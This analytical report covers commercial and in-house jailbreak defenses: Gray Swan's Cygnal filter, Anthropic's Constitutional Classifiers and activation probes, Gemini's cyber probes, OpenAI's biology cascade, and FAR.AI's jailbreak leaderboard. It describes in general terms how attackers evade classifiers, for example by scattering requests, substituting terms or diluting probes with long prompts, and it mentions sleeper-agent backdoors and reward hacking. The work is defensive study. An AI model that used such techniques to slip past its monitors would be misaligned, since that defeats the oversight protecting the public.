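*Gray Swan integration with TrueFoundry* (Dutta Gupta, 2026) explains how the Cygnal filter works with TrueFoundry's gateway, a product that connects applications to models. The customer writes rules in plain English, such as one against recommending specific investments. When a user sends a message, the gateway passes it to Cygnal and the model at the same time. Cygnal compares the message with the rules and returns a verdict, a list of any rules broken, and separate flags for disguised text and for instructions hidden in a tool's output. If Cygnal finds a violation, the gateway cancels the request to the model. *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the documentation for another gateway, LiteLLM, describes a score between 0 and 1 that the gateway can use to block requests or only monitor them.

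A check typically takes 100 to 300 milliseconds in Cygnal's two faster modes, and a commercial model usually takes at least 500 to respond, so the user shouldn't notice the check on the prompt. But the gateway has to wait for the model's answer before Cygnal can check it, which brings back the problem with streaming. The customer also has to decide what happens if Cygnal goes down. The strictest setting blocks every request until the filter is working again, while a more lenient one lets requests through unchecked.

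Gray Swan claims that Cygnal has the lowest bypass rate in the industry and better speed and accuracy than its competitors, but gives no figures alongside either claim. Dutta Gupta's timings come from a business partner. Independent evidence on commercial filters is hard to get, partly because of the terms of service that kept Young from testing them.

Cygnet's record is a good reason to wait for that evidence. *Gray Swan AI Bolsters Security For Major AI Firms* (Anthropic Unicorn News, 2024), which summarizes an earlier Forbes article, reported that Cygnet had resisted every attempt at Gray Swan's own jailbreaking event. In a separate study the same year, human testers often got past Cygnet with multi-turn conversations.

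### What frontier developers buy

Frontier developers provide most of Gray Swan's revenue, according to Forbes, which lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as clients. Forbes doesn't break the revenue down by product, but the work it describes for these clients is testing. OpenAI became the first customer less than a month after Gray Swan's launch, and used the startup's technology to test whether jailbreaks could make the o1 models produce violent content and malicious code. xAI once considered circuit breakers, but nothing in the article suggests that it bought them.

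The public record of this work is mostly in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's risks and safeguards. Link counts 11 recent ones that cite Gray Swan. (The company's page for Cygnal claims "all model system cards", which is hard to take literally.)

Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* describes a service developers can order, in which an attacking model adapted to the developer's own policies measures how much effort it takes to get a forbidden answer. The developer can use the results to compare versions of its model or configurations of its safeguards. Such a service could influence which defenses a developer deploys without supplying any of them. The founders' research on attacks has therefore reached frontier developers much more clearly than their research on defenses has.

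Kolter also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2024, and Forbes reports that he oversees major model launches as chair of its safety and security committee. *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* publicly introduces him as both a founder of Gray Swan and an OpenAI board member. When Gray Swan tests an OpenAI model, Kolter also has a role in overseeing that model's release, so the test is less independent than one by a company with no such tie. His board seat is not evidence that OpenAI uses circuit breakers or Cygnal.

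Gray Swan also held a competition with the UK government's AI Security Institute in spring 2025, in which people attacked AI agents. The institute's American counterpart co-judged it. Sponsorship from Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped raise the total prize money to $170,000, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with NVIDIA. The company says it pays for the evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control, and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It needs such a policy because many of the developers it ranks are also its customers. In the first results on reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended task), models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both clients, had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. The client relationship doesn't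 make the ranking wrong, and outsiders can examine the underlying results, which Gray Swan has released for reuse.

### Why attack data has value of its own

Gray Swan says it began by red-teaming for frontier developers, which led it to build the Arena. The Arena's competitions produce large amounts of data quickly. In one on indirect prompt injection, whose results were published in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, or nearly 600 per person. At least some attacks succeeded against every model.

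The data is also cheap. The 2024 championship offered $40,000 in prizes. A security engineer who told Forbes he had started for fun entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and won $10,000, less than $10 per challenge. A consultancy with salaried testers would struggle to match that price and would have fewer people to draw on. Gray Swan claimed more than 15,000 participants in May 2026 and more than 23,000 by December.

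New attacks from people are valuable because older ones soon become a poor test, as results from Young and from Nasr and colleagues suggest. Even a frontier developer might therefore pay for a steady supply of new attacks.

Gray Swan uses attacks from the Arena to help score models and, according to Forbes, to train both Shade and Cygnal. If a customer uses Shade to test Cygnal, the test attacks and the filter's training data come from the same source, so Cygnal will probably look better than it would against an attacker who has never entered the Arena.

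Scores from the competitions can also help developers market their models. VentureBeat used Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark to compare three models from late 2025, and reported attack success rates of 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, 12.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% for GPT-5.1. Anthropic could hardly have expected its rivals' customers to trust such a comparison if it had produced it itself, so an outside tester can sell credibility that a developer can't build in-house.

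### Why filters sell to companies that deploy models

Frontier developers already build their own filters, and the number of requests they handle gives them a financial reason to. Let B be the yearly cost of building and maintaining a filter, b the cost of running it on one request, and v a vendor's price per request. For n requests a year, buying is cheaper when

n(v − b) < B

Whether it is cheaper to buy a filter or build one depends on how many requests it handles. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter costs $2 million a year to build and maintain, and a vendor charges a tenth of a cent more per request than the filter would cost to run. A bank with 100,000 requests a day would pay the vendor an extra $36,500 a year and save nearly all of the $2 million. A chatbot with a billion requests a day would pay an extra $365 million. The two options cost the same at about 5.5 million requests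 a day. A large customer would negotiate a lower price, but the vendor would have to give up almost all its margin to compete with an in-house filter.

The cost of testing depends mainly on the number of models and versions, not on the number of users. Testing before release doesn't slow down answers, and an outage at the testing company doesn't affect the chatbot.

Banks and software companies have more reason to buy a filter. They need rules the model's developer would never impose on everyone, such as a ban on investment recommendations. Many also run agents that can send emails or open internal files, so a successful attack could cost them money or expose confidential data. For any that don't want to send customers' messages to another company, Gray Swan offers to install Cygnal on their own servers.

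The Information reported in *For Startups Safeguarding AI Models, Revenue Remains Modest* that corporate buyers had been slow to spend money on protection for AI models. One vendor, HiddenLayer, had annualized revenue of just over $5 million and told potential investors it was aiming for $30 million by the end of 2025. Investors evidently still expect the market to grow. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026 to expand its protection for running systems, according to Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, though the funding doesn't show how many companies are running a filter.

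According to Link, Gray Swan has more than 20 customers, including frontier developers. Its best-known business customer is Snowflake, a data company. Snowflake tests its own agents with Gray Swan's software and has built Gray Swan's runtime protection into its platform, so that its customers can use it too. This gives a filter from academic founders a route to users. However, Snowflake's venture arm has also invested in Gray Swan, so Snowflake's praise for the product is not independent.

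### Haize Labs and the companies that others bought

Haize Labs, which Leonard Tang started in 2024, had a closer connection to a deployed defense than Gray Swan did. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the guard classifiers that Anthropic went on to develop for production. Tang and two Haize colleagues, Nimit Kalra and Constantin Weisser, are among its authors. According to a footnote, unnamed outside organizations red-teamed an early version of the classifiers. Haize probably contributed this kind of testing, since red-teaming was part of its business. Co-authorship shows that Haize took part in the work, but not that Anthropic deployed a defense Haize had invented.

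*Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that Haize helped. Haize also sold guardrails and monitoring tools to large businesses, according to Dina (2026) in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*. On September 17, 2026, Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company, announced that it had bought Haize for an undisclosed sum. Haize's team became Beacon's applied research group, and its main job is now to work on AI for the 45 software companies that Beacon owns. Those companies' customers include campgrounds and construction firms, so Haize's methods may now reach many more small businesses.

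Security companies had already bought two startups with clearer academic origins. Yaron Singer, a Harvard computer scientist, co-founded Robust Intelligence, which sold automated tests and a filter it called an AI firewall. Its researchers helped invent TAP, the fluent attack that Google later used against Gemini. Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence. Invariant Labs, a spin-off from ETH Zurich, made guardrails for agents. Snyk, which sells security tools to programmers, bought it in June 2025. Both buyers sell mainly to businesses that build or run software, so the acquisitions took the research towards those businesses rather than into frontier models.

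In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, a company with no apparent academic origin that makes open-source tools for finding weaknesses in models and agents. Its founders had come from Discord and the identity-checking company Smile Identity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* put Promptfoo's reported valuation at $86 million after a 2025 funding round. OpenAI planned to build the tools into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, where customers would use them to test their own agents.

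## Classifiers and activation probes enter production, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, Anthropic and Google have published unusually detailed descriptions of the filters that protect their models. Anthropic began with guard classifiers that read text and added an activation probe within a year. Google also put probes into Gemini. Academics had studied probes since 2016, so these systems are a good place to look for outside research in production.

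### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues published the first version in January 2025. Their method starts with a "constitution", a set of plain-English rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the chemical-weapons constitution allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. It lists allowed subjects to limit how often the model refuses harmless requests.

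A language model without safety training then writes harmful and harmless requests based on the rules, along with answers to them. The team removes accidental refusals, then adds variety by translating the text, paraphrasing it and rewriting it as jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of known ones. WildGuard had similarly used a list of harms and mostly synthetic data. The constitution makes updates easier because Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples.

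The system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt and looks for harmful requests, and also for attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to the output classifier. The output classifier reads only the answer. It gives a new score after every token, so the service can stream the answer and cut it off when the score passes a threshold. Training minimizes

L = λ L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

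where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which acts as a stabilizer with weight λ. The classifier therefore learns to predict from an unfinished answer whether the finished one will be harmful. As training proceeds, pₜ gradually changes from the current score to the highest score so far, because a service that has stopped an answer can't take the decision back.

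### The prototype and the later version

Anthropic's best-known results come from two different systems. The prototype used classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to protect the same model, with rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses, and about 183 participated actively. Each tried to find one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why it is usually described as "over 3,000 hours".

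None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine contained more than six such answers. No report contained more than five answers that matched the unguarded model's detail. One report appeared completely successful because of a bug that released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Many of the best reports relied on very long answers or milder versions of the questions, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading.

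On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with only its safety training. The input classifier cut this to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because participants had altered their questions to get past the classifiers.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public service. For the later version, the team used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for both classifiers, added many more rules describing harmless content, and limited the rules on forbidden content to chemical weapons. Automated tests included 5,681 jailbreak attempts based on techniques left out of the training data. Their success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to under 5% with the classifiers.

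The later version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase was larger for harmless questions about chemistry. It also depended on how narrow the restricted subject was. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.

The bug bounty participants never attacked the later version. The January 2025 paper therefore shows that the earlier version resisted human attackers and that the later one used little enough compute and refused few enough requests to be practical, but it does not show that either version did both. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

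### How an activation probe works

Most of a guard classifier's cost comes from running a second language model over text that the main model has already processed. An activation probe avoids this by reusing the main model's activations. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation at one token, a list of numbers, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b so that the score z = w · h + b is high for harmful text. The function σ turns the score into a probability.

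Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A token in a recipe has the activation (0.5, 1). Its score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. A token in a weapons protocol has the activation (2, 0.5). Its score is 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92.

A real probe may use thousands of numbers from every layer, but it still needs far less arithmetic than a language model. A probe that uses 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

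A developer could run WildGuard in front of any chatbot, but each model needs its own probe, trained on that model's activations.

### Where probes came from

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method at the University of Montreal and its research institute, Mila. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of several image models to see how easily it could predict the correct label from that layer. They compared probes to thermometers, which take measurements at many places without affecting them. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer listed. The purpose was to understand neural networks, and the paper did not discuss misuse.

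*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which led to circuit breakers, used activations to study safety questions about language models, including honesty and harmlessness. The researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, the research group EleutherAI and six universities. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained deception probes on contrasting instructions modeled on the 2023 paper.

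Developers were also working on probes. In April 2024, Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained with backdoors. It trained the probes on generic questions and answers about whether the model was doing something dangerous, with no information about what activated the backdoors. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one.

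The outside work closest to a production filter is *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, June 2025). Its probes are meant to detect conversations in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. These are not jailbreaks, but the detection problem is similar. The four lead authors worked at LASR Labs, and the others at Mila, Harvard, Cambridge and two companies that don't train frontier models, NTT Research and Goodfire.

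McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using examples written by GPT-4o. The best probes performed about as well as separate language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using about a millionth of the compute. The researchers tried several ways to combine the scores of individual tokens, two of which they believed were new to probes. The softmax probe averages the scores, giving more weight to high-scoring tokens. The max-of-rolling-means probe averages the scores in every stretch of a fixed number of tokens and keeps the highest average.

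At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. McKenzie and colleagues thought this too weak for blocking users directly. They proposed a cascade in which the probe scores every conversation and a language model also scores the ones the probe is least certain about. The cascade then averages the two scores for those conversations. With the same amount of compute, it could outperform either part alone.

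Anthropic published a similar idea in 2025 in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. They also found that probes worked well as the first stage of a cascade.

### Judging answers together with their prompts

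In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first system's main weakness was an output classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking material and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model replace dangerous terms with innocent ones, so the answer made sense only when read with the prompt.

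Such disguises can make the answers worse. One attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. This protection may not last as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks and found that they reduced performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

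Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks each new part of the answer in light of it. Red-teamers attacked the old and new designs with eight questions about weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained more than five of the eight answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. But the exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, because a larger model had to read the answers.

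To reduce compute, the team put a classifier about a third of the size in front of the main one. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% to the main classifier. Because it never refuses anything, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated main classifier and other engineering improvements accounted for a threefold reduction, so adding the small classifier contributed less than a factor of two.

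In 569,000 attempts, participants in the bounty program found five high-risk vulnerabilities in this cascade, but no single attack that got the model to answer all eight questions at close to the level of an unguarded model. According to a footnote, experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### How Anthropic trained its probe

Anthropic next replaced the small classifier with a probe. A probe that monitors a streamed answer has to score each token, but Anthropic's training labels apply to whole exchanges. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and a probe that learned to flag those beginnings would cause false alarms. The team made two changes to deal with this.

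The first was to average the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 14, the average is −1, so one odd token can't trigger an alarm. In use, the system replaces this average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that it has to store only one number.

The second change was to weight the loss towards the tokens with the highest averages:

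L = Σₜ wₜ BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

Suppose a probe's averaged scores for a harmful exchange are −3, −2 and 4 at three points, the first two before anything harmful has appeared. An unweighted loss would average 1.73, nearly all of it from the harmless beginning, and would train the probe to flag that beginning. The weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, so the weighted loss is only 0.03. If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, the weighted loss would be about 4.0, compared with 1.4 without weights. The weighting therefore allows low scores until harm appears while heavily penalizing a confident false alarm.

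The team tested the probe on about 7,000 static attacks from earlier red teaming, none of them by people whose attempts appeared in the training data. About 1.4% succeeded against a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

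Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less similar than those of the two text classifiers, so one was more likely to catch what the other missed. The team chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which may slightly overstate the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

### The production system

In the final system, a probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system computes

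z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −5 give a combined score of 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6. With a threshold of zero, the classifier's score would outweigh the probe's and the answer would continue.

The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on production traffic |
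|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours, and nobody got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but red-teamers found so few that its lead over the two earlier designs could be due to chance.

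The saving in compute is much clearer. If the older design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on for further screening, and fewer than 1% of those exchanges would have been refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from a year earlier, but its table suggests a smaller improvement. Anthropic's newer implementation of the old design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe greatly reduced the compute the defense required without making it more permissive.

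The paper also states that Anthropic uses the system to guard Sonnet 4.5. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that Constitutional Classifiers also protect Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They add that later attacks have got past the deployed classifiers, in some cases with little loss in answer quality.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind described its probes in the same month, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The probes checked prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not its answers, for requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid because a security engineer's legitimate question can look very much like an attacker's.

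Probes trained on short prompts failed badly on long ones. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can put a short harmful request in a large amount of ordinary code. A linear probe that averages token scores is easily diluted this way. If the request has 50 tokens that each score 5, and the other 899,950 tokens each score −1, the average is −0.9997, compared with −1 without the request. In Google's tests, this kind of probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

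Training on long prompts fixed most of this but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the memory of Google's chips. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. One of these, MultiMax, computes

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

where yⱼ is a processed version of the activation at token j, and each vₕ is a separate list of weights. For each list, the probe keeps only the highest-scoring token, so harmless text can't dilute the signal. With a single list, the score in the example would be 5. The drawback is that a million harmless tokens provide a million chances for one of them to score high by accident.

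The design the researchers selected for further tests takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. A short harmful passage can still stand out, but a single odd token has less effect. The researchers also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. AlphaEvolve arrived at variants of MultiMax on its own.

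The table shows error rates in percent. For the story attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a narrative. The overall error also includes several other tests and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Story attacks missed | Overall error |
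|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Selected probe | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Best AlphaEvolve design | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

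The new designs solved most of the problem with long prompts. They helped much less against attacks that unfold over several turns or hide in a story, and Flash handled both clearly better. The story attacks were unsophisticated, since the attacking model wrote each one in a single try. A version that revised its prompts after feedback, as PAIR does, was not significantly more successful. Kramár and colleagues acknowledged that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cited the retest by Nasr and colleagues as evidence that doing so may be impossible.

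They also built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, sends every high-scoring exchange for a second check. Google's cascade cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone. Its error was also lower, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the two were about equally accurate.

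According to the paper, these findings informed Google's deployment of activation probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. The paper doesn't specify which probe design Google deployed, whether Google uses the cascade, or how many requests the probes block.

### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, which monitors conversations about biology. *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content relates to biology. If it does, a classifier that uses more compute checks it. OpenAI described a similar arrangement for its ChatGPT agent.

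OpenAI's first tier only has to detect a request's subject, which is easier than detecting harm. It sends both a biology student's homework question and a request for a weapon to the second tier. Anthropic's probe screens for harm from the start, so most harmless biology questions can pass without a second check.

Nothing in this description suggests that OpenAI's monitor reads activations or that its design came from an outside group.

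### Which parts came from outside

Each developer designed its own system and trained it on its own models, so none of this is direct adoption. The activation probe is the clearest case of component adoption, since the Anthropic and Google papers both cite Alain and Bengio and the 2023 work by Zou and colleagues. Google's paper describes probes as a diagnostic method that researchers later turned into a safety monitor.

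Google drew on later outside work in a more specific way. Kramár and colleagues made their selected design by combining an attention probe with the max of rolling means, which they credit to McKenzie and colleagues. If Google deployed something close to that design, a method from LASR Labs reached production within about seven months. The attention probe is less clearly an outside invention. Kramár and colleagues trace it to a 2025 paper by Subhash Kantamneni and others, including Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, who also worked on Google's probes.

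It is harder to tell what Anthropic borrowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls its weighted loss "closely related" to McKenzie and colleagues' softmax probe, but Anthropic weights each token's contribution to the training loss, while the softmax probe weights the token scores to produce one verdict for the whole text. The paper also lists smoothing as a difference, although McKenzie and colleagues' max-of-rolling-means probe averages scores over a moving window in much the same way.

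Anthropic was interested in probes before McKenzie and colleagues published. It had tested them on sleeper agents in 2024, and in January 2025 Sharma and colleagues suggested training linear probes on their synthetic data. The two groups may well have arrived at similar designs independently. The cascade is weak evidence that either group borrowed from the other, because it is much older than language models. Kramár and colleagues trace it to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images.

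Anthropic's researchers built on the general idea of a guard classifier, but developed the constitution, the method of generating data from it, and the exchange classifier themselves. They relied on outsiders for data and testing. To set thresholds, Anthropic used WildChat, a public dataset from academic researchers, for both generations of classifiers, and OR-Bench for the first. Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute attacked prototypes of the first generation. The UK institute, its US counterpart and the nonprofit FAR.AI attacked versions of the second.

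Sharma and colleagues considered classifiers more flexible and easier to deploy than circuit breakers or latent adversarial training, because classifiers don't require changing how the main model is trained. They also doubted that methods based on a model's internals could match classifiers against universal jailbreaks on their own. A year later, Anthropic's production system combined such a method with a classifier.

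## Which developers had deployed publicly described defenses by late 2026

Four developers of closed models, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, have described at least some of the defenses they run. The table lists defenses they have documented. Developers keep some defenses secret, so they may run others that the table doesn't list.

| Developer | Layers | Harms | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refusal training, activation probe, exchange classifier, stricter filters for accounts with repeated violations | Mass-casualty weapons | Claude Sonnet 4.5; Constitutional Classifiers also protect Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 |
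| OpenAI | Safe-completion training, topic classifier followed by a stronger one, API-level protections, investigations | Biological misuse, cyberattacks, distillation | ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-6.2 |
| Google | Adversarial training, activation probes on prompts | Prompt injection (training), cyberattacks (probes) | Gemini 2.5, user-facing versions of Gemini |
| xAI | Refusal training, system prompts, filters on inputs and outputs | Malicious use in general | Grok |

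The entry for xAI is the least specific because it comes from a company-wide framework, not from an account of one model's safeguards.

### What outsiders found in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to the excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI noticed that both models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

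OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes using model training, classifiers, API-level protections and investigations to defend against distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers without permission to train another model. OpenAI writes that these safeguards have become more like the ones it uses for biology and cybersecurity.

The biosecurity group SecureBio tested some of the layers separately before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of Astra that rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when its biological classifiers were switched off. Versions with the full production safeguards refused all of these requests, presumably because the classifiers blocked the model's answers, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. SecureBio reported the problem on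 October 30, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard of July 2026

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, made the most direct comparison of the four developers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, they ran the same attacks on a flagship model from each company. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, and the other 44 disguise it, add context or follow up on the model's answer. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

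The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information without stating a purpose, and half made the harmful purpose clear. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each variant on eight requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least four. Those that passed then had to work on half of another 24 requests. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 requests in a domain.

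| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-built | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert's variants were not tailored to any particular model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also withstood every variant. Ten of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains.

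The $58 and $278 are averages, the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first success:

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N / W) × r

Here N is the number of variants, c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of variants that pass the eight-request screen, and W is the expected number that pass both the screen and a longer test on 103 requests. The factor r corrects for near-duplicate variants. As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs five cents, 10% of variants pass the screen, one in 100 passes both tests, and r is 2. The attacker would expect to spend 0.05 × 17.5 × 100 × 2 = $175.

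On this measure, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost between $102 (chemical) and $206 (cyber) in the four domains where the random search found one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range was $307 to $581. The search found no universal jailbreak for biology in either model.

If no variant works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead set W to about 3, the largest value consistent with finding no working variants at 95% confidence, which gives the $14,200 figure. They report the same figure for biology on Grok and Gemini and for every domain on Claude and GPT. The figure therefore reflects how extensively FAR.AI searched, and breaking Claude and GPT could cost slightly more than $14,200 or much more.

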